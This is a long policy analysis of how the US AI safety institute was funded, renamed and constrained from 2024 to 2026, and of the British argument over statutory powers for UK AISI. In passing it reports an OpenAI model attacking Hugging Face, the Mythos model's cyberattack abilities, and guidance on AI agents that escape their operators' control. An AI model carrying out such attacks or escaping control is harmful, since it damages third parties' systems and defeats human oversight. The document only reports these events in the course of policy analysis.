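The $55 million is a minimum, but the institute's $10 million is a maximum, so NIST could have given the institute less and still followed the instruction. Advocates would have gained something by getting "no less than" applied to the institute's money too, even if the sum stayed the same. The distinction is easy to miss. MacKenzie described the $55 million as a maximum in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, ARI's announcement after the House vote.

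Both chambers then have to pass the same text. The fiscal 2026 bill, packaged with two others, passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15 in January 2026, more than three months into the year it funds. Appropriators had spent December negotiating the figures. Those negotiations are the last good opportunity for lobbyists, because by the floor votes the only question left is usually whether to pass the bill.

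Some bargaining continues after the president signs a spending bill. Under the fiscal 2026 deal, agencies had to give the appropriators a spending plan within 45 days and could not cut a programme named in the statement without the appropriators' approval. Agencies may also be slow to spend the money they get. In fiscal 2025, NIST had $51 million for AI but committed only $38 million, and it had the equivalent of 67 full-time staff for 81 posts. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, but they suggest that the institute would need time to hire more testers if its funding suddenly increased.

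### What the funding letters asked for

In April 2024 the coalition asked Congress to give NIST the $48 million the agency had officially requested for AI in fiscal 2025 (Federation of American Scientists, 2024), and objected to cuts in the latest federal budget. Endorsing an agency's figure is a sensible tactic, since the agency has already justified it and the appropriators' staff know what it would buy.

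The lobbying did not produce more money for the institute. Congress failed to agree on a new spending bill for commerce, justice and science and extended the previous year's funding through fiscal 2025, so the institute received $10 million again. NIST's records show $51 million for AI in total that year, more than the $48 million requested. The two figures may not cover the same work, though, because NIST has since regrouped its programmes, as the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) explains.

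ARI led another letter in 2025, with about two dozen signatories, this time against a proposed cut. The administration wanted to take $150 million from NIST's research and standards work, and Congress refused, according to a summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee. ARI celebrated a "major increase" for NIST, from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion.

That description is generous, because $663 million of the $690 million increase was for projects that individual legislators had requested, many of them local. Funding for NIST's laboratory programmes, which include its AI work, fell by $13 million. The achievement was avoiding a much larger cut, and ARI can claim only part of the credit. Congress also rejected deep cuts at other science agencies, so many appropriators would probably have protected NIST without the letter.

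In April 2026 the coalition reminded the House appropriators that Congress had provided $55 million for NIST's AI work the year before, including $10 million for the institute. It asked them to increase these sums but gave them no figure to aim for. This made the request easy to sign, since almost any increase would satisfy it.

In the same month the president made a larger request, of $73 million for AI at NIST, including the $27 million for the institute. But he proposed to pay for it with cuts elsewhere in the agency, including $53 million from basic measurement science and $30 million from quantum research. AI was the only programme whose budget would grow. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies had asked Congress to prioritise NIST as a whole, so they may have been reluctant to endorse a budget that would shrink it. This is a guess, because the letter does not mention the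 request.

### What the institute has to spend in 2026

The institute has slightly more than its appropriation suggests. Transformer adds half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the institute receives over two years:

$10 million + ($10 million ÷ 2) = $15 million

The extra money is temporary. Congress created the fund in 2017 to help civilian agencies modernise their technology, and the General Services Administration, which manages government property and purchasing, oversees it. The fund's managers have preferred full repayment since May 2025 but still allow partial repayment for some urgent projects, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. If the institute has to repay everything, it will owe the equivalent of a full year's appropriation. It cannot rely on a second loan, because appropriators in both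 chambers have proposed only $5 million of new money for the entire fund in fiscal 2027.

UK AISI has £66 million a year, according to Pralle and colleagues. At an assumed exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound, that is about $89 million, almost nine times the US institute's appropriation and six times its total with the loan. At $1.25 to the pound, it would still be more than eight times the appropriation. The comparison excludes the extra money in Britain's October 2026 Budget.

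The president's request would narrow the gap, but with $27 million the US institute would still have less than a third of the British budget, even though most of the leading developers are American.

### Why H.R. 9363 stops at $20 million

Transformer attributes the $20 million ceiling in H.R. 9363 to a procedural rule. A bill cannot allocate more to an agency than the House Appropriations Committee allows, and the committee's current limit for the institute is $20 million.

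The rule may also help explain why Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment at the June markup, though he cited the lack of a reliable estimate. The rule would still have been an obstacle even with a reliable estimate. Transformer's two sources say the rule stopped the larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them, which conflicts with the accounts in FedScoop and Roll Call.

Obernolte raised the institute's funding again at a House hearing on 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed its model's attack on Hugging Face. He said the institute really needed "closer to $100 million a year". Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, agreed that it could "certainly benefit from more resources" but did not endorse that figure. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had already said at the markup that she would have supported the $100 million amendment.

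Kratsios's answer was in line with the president's request for $27 million, but H.R. 9363 would authorise only $20 million. Appropriators have funded the institute for three years without authorisation, so the bill would not necessarily stop them from providing more. But if the bill passed, a legislator who wanted to hold spending down could cite the ceiling Congress had just agreed.

A ceiling also doesn't guarantee any funding. H.R. 9363 would allow up to $120 million over the six fiscal years from 2027 to 2032, but appropriators could legally keep providing $10 million a year, for a total of $60 million. Obernolte's figure would allow $600 million over the same period without requiring Congress to provide any of it. A higher ceiling would be useful in practice because advocates could cite it every spring as the amount Congress had considered reasonable.

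| Sum | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Provided by Congress |
| Technology loan | $10 million over two years | In use; repayment terms may apply |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Congress has not decided |
| H.R. 9363 | Up to $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | Approved in committee; not law |
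| Obernolte's amendment | Up to $100 million a year | Withdrawn |
| UK AISI, for comparison | £66 million a year (about $89 million) | Current yearly funding |

### Where the fiscal 2027 money stands

The House Appropriations Committee sent its bill, *H.R. 8845* (2026), to the full chamber on 15 May, less than four weeks after the coalition's letter. It would give NIST $1.3 billion, below the $1.85 billion that the signatories had asked Congress to maintain and increase. Most of the difference comes from funding fewer projects requested by individual legislators, but NIST's laboratory programmes would also lose $119 million, leaving them with $725 million, slightly less than the president requested.

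The Senate Appropriations Committee did not publish its version until 12 November, and the text is still a draft for markup. The committee's bill summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and mentions AI among the fields it should support. Neither chamber's headline figures show the institute's share. Appropriators could still increase that share, as the president wants, but the House would have to find the money in a shrinking laboratory budget.

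For now, the institute depends on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running while Congress negotiates the full-year bills. President Trump signed the current one on 2 September. It holds spending largely at fiscal 2026 levels until 11 December, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). The institute can therefore expect money at a rate of about $10 million a year, with no increase to pay for the 34 new posts.

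Congress is unlikely to finish the full-year bills before the deadline. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits Still* reported that by 30 November the House had passed three of the twelve and the Senate none. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* said another stopgap appeared inevitable. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican appropriator, expected one lasting until February or March. A dispute over money for the Iran war could help prevent agreement even on a stopgap, and without one federal agencies will face their third funding lapse of the year.

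A stopgap can contain exceptions, known as anomalies, for programmes that need more than last year's money. The White House has sent Congress a list of anomalies for a stopgap lasting until 31 March. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) highlights NASA's moon programme, missile defence and submarines, but not the institute. Advocates who want more testing capacity this winter would have to persuade the negotiators to add an anomaly within days.

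Their chances may improve if the decision is delayed until the new year. Patty Murray and Rosa DeLauro, the Democrats in line to lead the two appropriations committees, both received the April 2024 letter, and DeLauro also received the 2026 one. Murray has argued for leaving the decision to the new Congress. Akin expects both to demand limits on "pocket rescissions", in which a president proposes to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that it expires before Congress can respond. Such limits would help protect any money appropriated for the institute.

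The Democrats will still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. But Trump has already requested $27 million for the institute, so advocates can press for nearly three times its current appropriation without exceeding his request.

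## How the US institute survived a change of government

Soon after returning to the presidency in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked the Biden executive order on AI that had led to the founding of the US institute. However, the revocation did not undo the institute's creation, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*. The institute also had some backing in budget law. In a funding letter that Public Knowledge (2025) published that spring, supporters reminded the House that NIST could already spend up to $10 million a year to "establish and operate" it.

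The administration would therefore have had to decide separately to close the institute, and it never did. Instead it renamed the institute twice, forced out a director and restricted what the staff could publish. Each time, the institute's supporters had to decide whether to object or go along.

### The threatened cuts of early 2025

Supporters began lobbying the new government early. In February 2025 five nonprofits, including ARI and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders to support Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary. They praised his backing for NIST's work on standards, according to Axios' *Commerce pick Lutnick gets tech nonprofit backing* (2025). At his confirmation hearing Lutnick had called NIST "an essential hub of knowledge" and said he wanted a "light-touch" approach to AI.

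Other signs were worse for the institute. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced that she was leaving. Its staff were not invited to an AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

On 19 February news organisations reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, targeting those still on probation, which typically lasts a year in federal agencies. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new, so the dismissals could have emptied it without anyone deciding to close it. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) said it was unclear whether officials objected to the institute's work or were picking the people who were easiest to fire.

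Brad Carson of ARI called the cuts "a gift to China". Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said that eliminating the institute would do nothing to make American companies more competitive. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, still warned of catastrophe but added that the savings would be "trivial".

Two letters to Lutnick followed in March, with very different positions on the institute. The AI Innovators Alliance (2025), comprising ARI's Eric Gastfriend and 20 others, mostly heads of small technology companies, defended the AI Safety Institute by name. They wrote that the government needed to understand what frontier models could do and that the institute's role was to provide this insight. They also warned that the European Union or China would set the rules if there were no American standards.

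Four days later, ARI, the Center for AI Policy and six industry groups and think tanks sent the second letter, i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025). It contains neither the institute's name nor the word "safety". The signatories traced NIST's AI work to an order Trump had signed in 2019 and accepted "the need to shift priorities toward a security-focused approach". No individual company signed, though 38 had signed the October 2024 letter. Companies may have been wary of criticising a government that had been in office for only seven weeks.

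Leaving out the institute's name was probably deliberate, since it avoided drawing attention to a body that the Biden administration had founded. But it also weakened the request, because Lutnick could have protected NIST's AI work in general and still closed the institute.

Democrats in Congress were blunter. House Science Committee Democrats (2025) told NIST's leadership to "stand up for NIST's critical work" and accused Elon Musk's cost-cutting unit of planning to "slash and burn" the agency. Another group of House members asked Lutnick to explain the dismissals and the further job cuts he planned (Office of Rep. April McClain Delaney, *Reps McClain Delaney, SST Ranking Member Lofgren and Neguse Lead 19 Colleagues*).

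Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025) reported that NIST had dismissed 73 probationary employees by 10 March. That was about a seventh of the number in the first reports. The supporters' protests may have kept the number down, but a federal judge had also told the government's personnel office to withdraw its instruction to fire probationary staff. Lutnick's own regard for NIST is another possible reason.

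### A new name and a security mission

Some Republicans wanted to keep the institute but rename it. Representative Jay Obernolte said in February 2025 that he would reintroduce his bill to call it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Think tanks presented the institute as a way to achieve Trump's aims. The Federation of American Scientists told the administration that its goals would require building on existing government expertise, including the institute's. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argued that companies would scare away customers if they rushed untrustworthy models to market.

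Lutnick already held a similar view. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him asking at an awards ceremony on 27 May, "Has someone checked out this model? Is this a safe model?" He wanted a place where people could get an answer, but he did not want to regulate.

A week later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the center would keep much of the institute's earlier work. Its staff would still sign voluntary agreements with developers, help industry write voluntary standards and test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

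Other tasks reflected the new government's priorities. The staff would look for hidden back doors in rival countries' AI systems, track international competition and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Lutnick's own words sounded more hostile than the list of tasks. He complained that national security had long been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations".

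FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the institute's main role as "more or less the same". Carson agreed and welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". His statement, which MacKenzie published in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, did not mention that the new name dropped the word "safety". He went straight on to the next request, for more resources and authority.

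In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan put the renamed institute, CAISI, in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. Under the plan, CAISI would also study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) had sent the White House its recommendations for the plan in March, but it is hard to tell whether they influenced these passages. Either way, supporters could now defend the institute by citing the president's own policy.

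### A director for four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the institute. Anthropic was then in open conflict with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to national security.

Burns started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday because of his past at Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Commerce Department told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, only that it had "decided to move in a different direction". Mitchell's sources said this happened while Burns was still onboarding.

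The Post relied on anonymous sources. But the Wall Street Journal also reported that the White House had asked Burns to resign, and the department had an obvious reason to make the change sound routine. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office during Trump's first term, replaced Burns.

### The halt to publication

On 5 May NIST announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the institute test their models. White House officials told the institute to take the announcement down while they finished a new executive order. The Wall Street Journal reported this in June, in an article that Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

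Trump signed the order on 2 June, directing the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Some officials complained that the institute was already doing this work. About a week later, the Journal reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others had told the institute to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order.

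OpenAI talked to administration officials about the importance of preserving the institute's power and publicly called for the institute to have more resources and responsibilities. It may also have had a commercial motive, since security agencies could be slower to clear new models than a civilian tester the company already knew.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and White House science director Michael Kratsios on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He pointed out that the institute had published research on security flaws in DeepSeek's models so that businesses could avoid unsafe Chinese products. He praised the administration's security work and the NSA's expertise, and asked the White House to let the institute work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible".

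The halt was only partial. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June, after the Journal's report, and the institute published an assessment of it before Fall resigned in July. The institute has also continued to publish guidance. According to NIST, it is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

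The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* nevertheless reported in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research. The two accounts would be consistent if officials still allow reports on Chinese models and on testing methods but block findings about American models. Nobody has publicly confirmed such a rule. If one exists, the institute can publish research that helps the United States compete, but the public learns little about the models Americans use most.

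### A small part in the Mythos and Fable decisions

In June 2026, Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. Lutnick then signed the letter imposing export controls on Anthropic, and the company's Mythos and Fable models went offline, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

The institute's own department issued the order, but the institute played only a technical role. Fall received a briefing on what the model could do, and on the Monday after the shutdown he held technical meetings with Anthropic and government officials. Transformer reported that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access. Lutnick lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks and said Anthropic had dealt with the government's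 concerns.

Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) blamed the shutdown largely on personality clashes between the company and officials, but a White House official said "our hands were tied". Neither account describes a test result settling the argument, though the institute's findings on the models are secret and may have influenced the decision more than reporters could see.

In July the White House launched another project without the institute. It named the Commerce Department as a participant in Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, but did not name the institute. Fall resigned the same month after about three months in the job, and the administration did not say why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has led the institute on an acting basis since.

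### Super intelligence and the move towards the White House

The second renaming came from an order covering the whole executive branch. On 29 September 2026, Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). According to the order, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, the new term better captured the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

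CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

A change of supervisors could matter more. Under the plan reported in October, three of the institute's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA. Cairncross had told the institute to stop publishing. In November the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, in which the White House had asked the institute's officials to report informally to one of its offices. It is unclear whether anyone has moved.

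### How the supporters adapted

Supporters of the institute repeatedly used the same approach. They accepted the government's choice of name, gave Trump credit for the work, and then asked for the functions that both parties wanted, preferably through a Republican.

Carson wrote to Trump on 11 May 2026, less than three weeks after the White House had forced out Burns. He did not mention Burns's removal, but praised the administration's "critical investments in CAISI" and its reported plan to screen models before release (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

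In his letter, Carson asked for the institute to have at least an advisory role in any review of models, and for a public catalogue of test methods and findings. He also suggested that officials should not review a company's models while their agency was in a legal or contract dispute with it. The letter does not name Anthropic, but the rule would have covered its dispute with the Pentagon. He added that the next administration could easily reverse an executive order, so Congress should put the system into law.

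He got little of this in the short term. Three weeks later Trump assigned other agencies to measure models' cyberattack abilities, and officials then restricted publication. ARI's polite letters kept it on speaking terms with the White House, but there is no sign that the letters changed these decisions.

Republican allies can say things that ARI cannot. Budd, for example, could question the publication halt without seeming to attack Trump.

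Politicians who support the institute may want it for different reasons. When Obernolte announced his bill at a hearing in January 2026, he said the institute's model evaluations were essential for giving regulators the tools they need. MeriTalk reported that Kratsios also supported the bill but wanted the institute to concentrate on standards. With that focus, it could keep its name, budget and legal protection while testing very few models.

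### How much of the institute is left

The table compares the institute in spring 2024, when it had a full leadership team, with the institute in late 2026. The 2024 details come mainly from FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*.

| | Spring 2024 (AISI) | Late 2026 (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Main tasks | Safety research, testing and guidance, including on marking AI-generated content | Security testing, voluntary standards, assessment of foreign AI, resistance to foreign regulation |
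| Outside partners | Consortium of more than 200 members, including universities, unions and nonprofits | "Industry's primary point of contact"; the consortium continues without "safety" in its name |
| Leadership | A permanent director and six other named leaders | An acting director who also runs NIST |
| Supervision | NIST and the Commerce Department | The same on paper, with informal reporting to the White House |
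| Legal protection | None | None |

The institute's testing work has survived best. Transformer's sources said in July 2026 that the institute was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who joined as head of AI safety in 2024, was still there. The institute had reached agreements with more developers, though the White House did not want to publicize them. With expert staff and access to unreleased models, it can still do substantive work.

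The US institute's staffing is more fragile. UK AISI has more than three times as many people, according to Transformer, and the Associated Press says the American institute has lost staff. An acting director who runs all of NIST has less time for the institute and less freedom to argue with the White House.

Independence is harder to compare because the institute never had much. Biden's commerce secretary chose the first leadership team, which included a former White House official. Senior officials later intervened more often, and in 2026 they decided who could lead the institute, whether it could announce agreements and which findings it could publish.

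### Did adaptation save the institute or surrender its mission?

Those who think adaptation worked can point out that the institute nearly lost most of its staff in February 2025. If its supporters had insisted on the word "safety", they would have been defending a Biden project to a government that had just revoked Biden's order. Accepting the new language helped keep a team of testers in place until Mythos and other powerful models made the government want such tests. In October 2026 the institute helped write guidance on a classic safety concern, AI agents that escape their operators' control.

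It is harder to show that the institute survived because of its supporters' efforts. Lutnick had his own reasons to want a tester, and developers found the institute useful, so the government might have kept it without any letters.

Serena Oduro of Data & Society, a research organisation that studies technology's effects on society, argues that the US institute lost its mission. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025), she writes that it was meant to advance AI safety together with academics and civil society, whereas CAISI exists mainly to serve industry and national competitiveness. None of CAISI's tasks concerns discrimination or other harms to the public. Early in 2025 the administration had told the institute's staff to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" in AI models, according to a Wired report cited in Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI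 Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*.

Oduro's account suggests that much of this loss began while Biden was still president. At a NIST workshop in November 2023, she asked for civil society's concerns to feature in every working group of the new consortium. NIST did not adopt the idea, and it later turned the planned group on society and technology into one on safety and security. Adaptation to Trump therefore explains only part of the defeat of the groups that cared most about bias.

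The security language also worked against the groups that used it, because once they agreed that testing AI was a matter of national security, the NSA and other security agencies had a strong claim to do it themselves, and in secret. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration's focus on national security favours executive discretion and secrecy over consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The groups were not solely responsible, since Mythos could carry out cyberattacks and the security agencies would have taken an interest whatever ARI had written. But groups that had accepted a "security-focused approach" in March 2025 were poorly placed to object when security officials took charge in June 2026.

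Adaptation probably helped save the testers, but it did little for their independence and nothing for the work on social harms. A group worried mainly about weapons or loss of control may have found that trade-off acceptable, but little remains of what the civil-rights and consumer groups that had signed the April 2024 letter wanted.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that they will ask how the institute's mission has changed and whether the loss of leaders and staff has affected its independence. Hearings could reveal findings that the White House has kept private. They could also make the institute a partisan cause again, which would make it harder for Republicans such as Budd and Obernolte to keep defending it.

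## The British argument over legal powers for the institute

British governments have treated UK AISI better than the US government has treated its own institute. Three prime ministers from two parties have kept it open and let it grow. But Parliament has never passed a law about it, and British campaigners disagree about what such a law should do. Some want to protect the institute from ministers, and others want to give it power over AI companies. Two parliamentary committees want to create a new regulator.

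### Growth without a statute

The institute opened under Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, with about two dozen researchers. By September 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many had taken a pay cut to join, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. But it is still legally a team inside a ministry, and ministers can change its work without asking Parliament.

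In February 2025, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in Keir Starmer's Labour government, announced the institute's new name at a security conference in Munich and said its work "won't change". But a press release from his Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The original testing plan had included bias. If a law had listed the institute's duties, Kyle might have needed Parliament's consent to drop one.

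The lack of a statute also leaves Parliament with little power over the institute. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete. Byrne wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026) that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and had waited almost two months for a reply, which proposed a date when MPs would be away at party conferences. The institute appeared before the committee in October. A founding law could require regular reports to Parliament, much as H.R. 9363 would require yearly reports to Congress.

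### Why access depends on goodwill

Developers show the institute their models under voluntary agreements, and some have declined to do so. In 2024 the Commons science committee found that the institute had been unable to test certain models before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access; such a refusal would have broken an agreement made at Bletchley Park.

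Access then improved, and in August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. This was out of date within weeks, because on 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI for pre-release testing, the first time it had left the institute out. De Zoete told Byrne that nobody outside the United States had been given the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The White House's request to withhold other new models followed later that month.

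When access returned in October, Narayan said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

These failures had different causes. A British law could overcome a company's reluctance, which seems to have been the problem in 2024. It would help less against a request from the US government, because the company would face conflicting demands from both governments and has far more to fear from the US government.

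### What became of the 2024 promise

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Ritchie recalls in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. The King's Speech that July, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Both sentences concern duties on companies, and neither mentions the institute.

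ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans and could escape their control), says the government promised in early 2025 to turn the institute from an advisory body into a statutory one. It says the promise was part of the government's response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of recommendations for using AI to boost growth. ControlAI cites the promise in support of making the institute a regulator. But a statutory body can still be limited to giving advice, so the government could have kept the promise without regulating anyone.

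Ministers indicated that a draft AI bill would be ready by the end of 2024, and later that a consultation would come in late 2025. In March 2026 Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion article, noted that neither had appeared. A new session of Parliament began in May, still without an AI bill.

The government's stated reason is that regulators should deal with AI where people use it. Under this approach, financial regulators oversee a bank's AI system, whichever company built the underlying model. In a written answer of April 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan said this was right for the vast majority of systems and that the institute's role was to gather evidence on the risks. Ritchie replies that some models are now dangerous in their own right. He argues that in 2024 the case for regulating them relied on what AI might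 one day do, but that Mythos has since found thousands of unknown security flaws.

Narayan's position shifted several times in 2026. In August he said binding rules could follow if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public. At Labour's autumn conference he refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", arguing that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), the technology lawyer John Buyers said the minister was overstating the law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but that is different from a ban. Copyright law also doesn't help the institute test models that American companies train in the United States.

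In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that researches AI's effects on society, told ITPro that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

### Four designs for a law

"Statutory footing" can describe proposals that would have very different effects on AI companies.

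The most modest proposal is a law that would only protect the institute itself. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a paper from the Tony Blair Institute think tank, recommends making UK AISI an independent arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run from day to day. The institute would study how to test frontier systems, promote international standards and support outside assessments of developers' safety practices. Ministers could no longer close it or change its mission by announcement alone, but companies would not have to cooperate with it.

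A legal right of access would oblige developers to show the institute their models, but it would not let the institute stop a release, whatever its testers found. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of each power as a separate gap in British law, and Parliament could grant one without the other.

In a briefing on British policy, ControlAI proposes turning UK AISI into a regulator that licenses frontier developers and can block releases. The rules would apply to companies whose models exceed set levels of computing power and general ability. The people who test a model would then work for the body that decides whether it can be released.

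The business committee instead wants Parliament to give the enforcement powers to a separate regulator and leave the institute to provide scientific advice.

The White House's September 2026 request is a useful test of the four designs, and the last column shows how each would probably have worked.

| Design | New duty on developers | Who could stop a release | Likely effect in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
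| Law that only secures the institute | None | Nobody | None, since access would still be voluntary |
| Legal right of access | Show models to the institute | Nobody | Companies would have had to defy Washington, break British law or delay their British launch |
| Institute that can block releases | Obtain a licence from the institute | The institute | No British launch until the institute had tested the models |
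| Separate regulator advised by the institute | Prove safety claims and admit independent evaluators | The regulator | No British launch if the regulator insisted on evidence first |

Ministers could also hold the strongest power themselves. Members of the House of Lords proposed letting a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, through amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services. The government rejected this "kill switch". According to Mondaq (2026), which publishes law firms' commentary, the Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" because blocking a system at home would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. The same objection applies to any British power to block releases, though such a power could still keep an unsafe product out of British hospitals and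 banks.

### Where the research bodies and companies stand

The Ada Lovelace Institute has focused more on the lack of duties for companies than on UK AISI's legal form. Its director, Gaia Marcus, warned that "wait and see" inevitably becomes "whack-a-mole", with the government chasing one harm after another. In a Lords debate in June 2026, a speaker who wanted AI principles in law cited the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

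The Tony Blair Institute also wants legislation, but a much narrower kind. It describes a bill on frontier safety as only the first part of what AI governance needs. Both organisations therefore support an AI bill but disagree about how much the first bill should regulate.

The trade association techUK has asked for more money for the institute. Its account of the Bletchley summit, *AI Safety*, stressed that governments and industry should work together to understand the risks while seizing the opportunities. That fits the voluntary arrangement well, and a law that only secured the institute would not change that arrangement.

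Some developers now go further than the trade association. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements, with independent assessments and rules on when development should slow or stop. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* pointed out that this could benefit OpenAI commercially, since rich companies can afford compulsory testing more easily than smaller rivals. OpenAI wanted the rules to focus on the largest developers, which makes a commercial motive less likely but doesn't rule it out. Anthropic has proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies to check that the companies keep their safety commitments.

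The developers also have channels of influence that the research bodies lack. In a September 2026 letter published by UK Parliament, a parliamentarian asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face. The letter also raised concerns about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister and chair of the government's research agency ARIA, who had accepted a global lobbying role. He would bring close knowledge of British AI policy to the job, though his move doesn't show that anyone blocked the AI bill.

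### ControlAI's campaign and bill

ControlAI has worked mainly through individual members of Parliament. By September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers had backed calls for a ban on superintelligence, TechRadar reported. That is a small share of the well over 1,000 members of the two Houses, but a substantial group for a demand this radical.

Its arguments had appeared in Labour's own press by December 2025. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a Labour politician reminded the government of its manifesto and asked for a bill that would make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. The politician proposed UK AISI as "the regulator of choice" because it already had the technical expertise, and blamed "competing priorities" for the delay.

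ControlAI then drafted its own bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. It would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence and require the government to monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could help someone build it. Britain would also have to seek an international ban.

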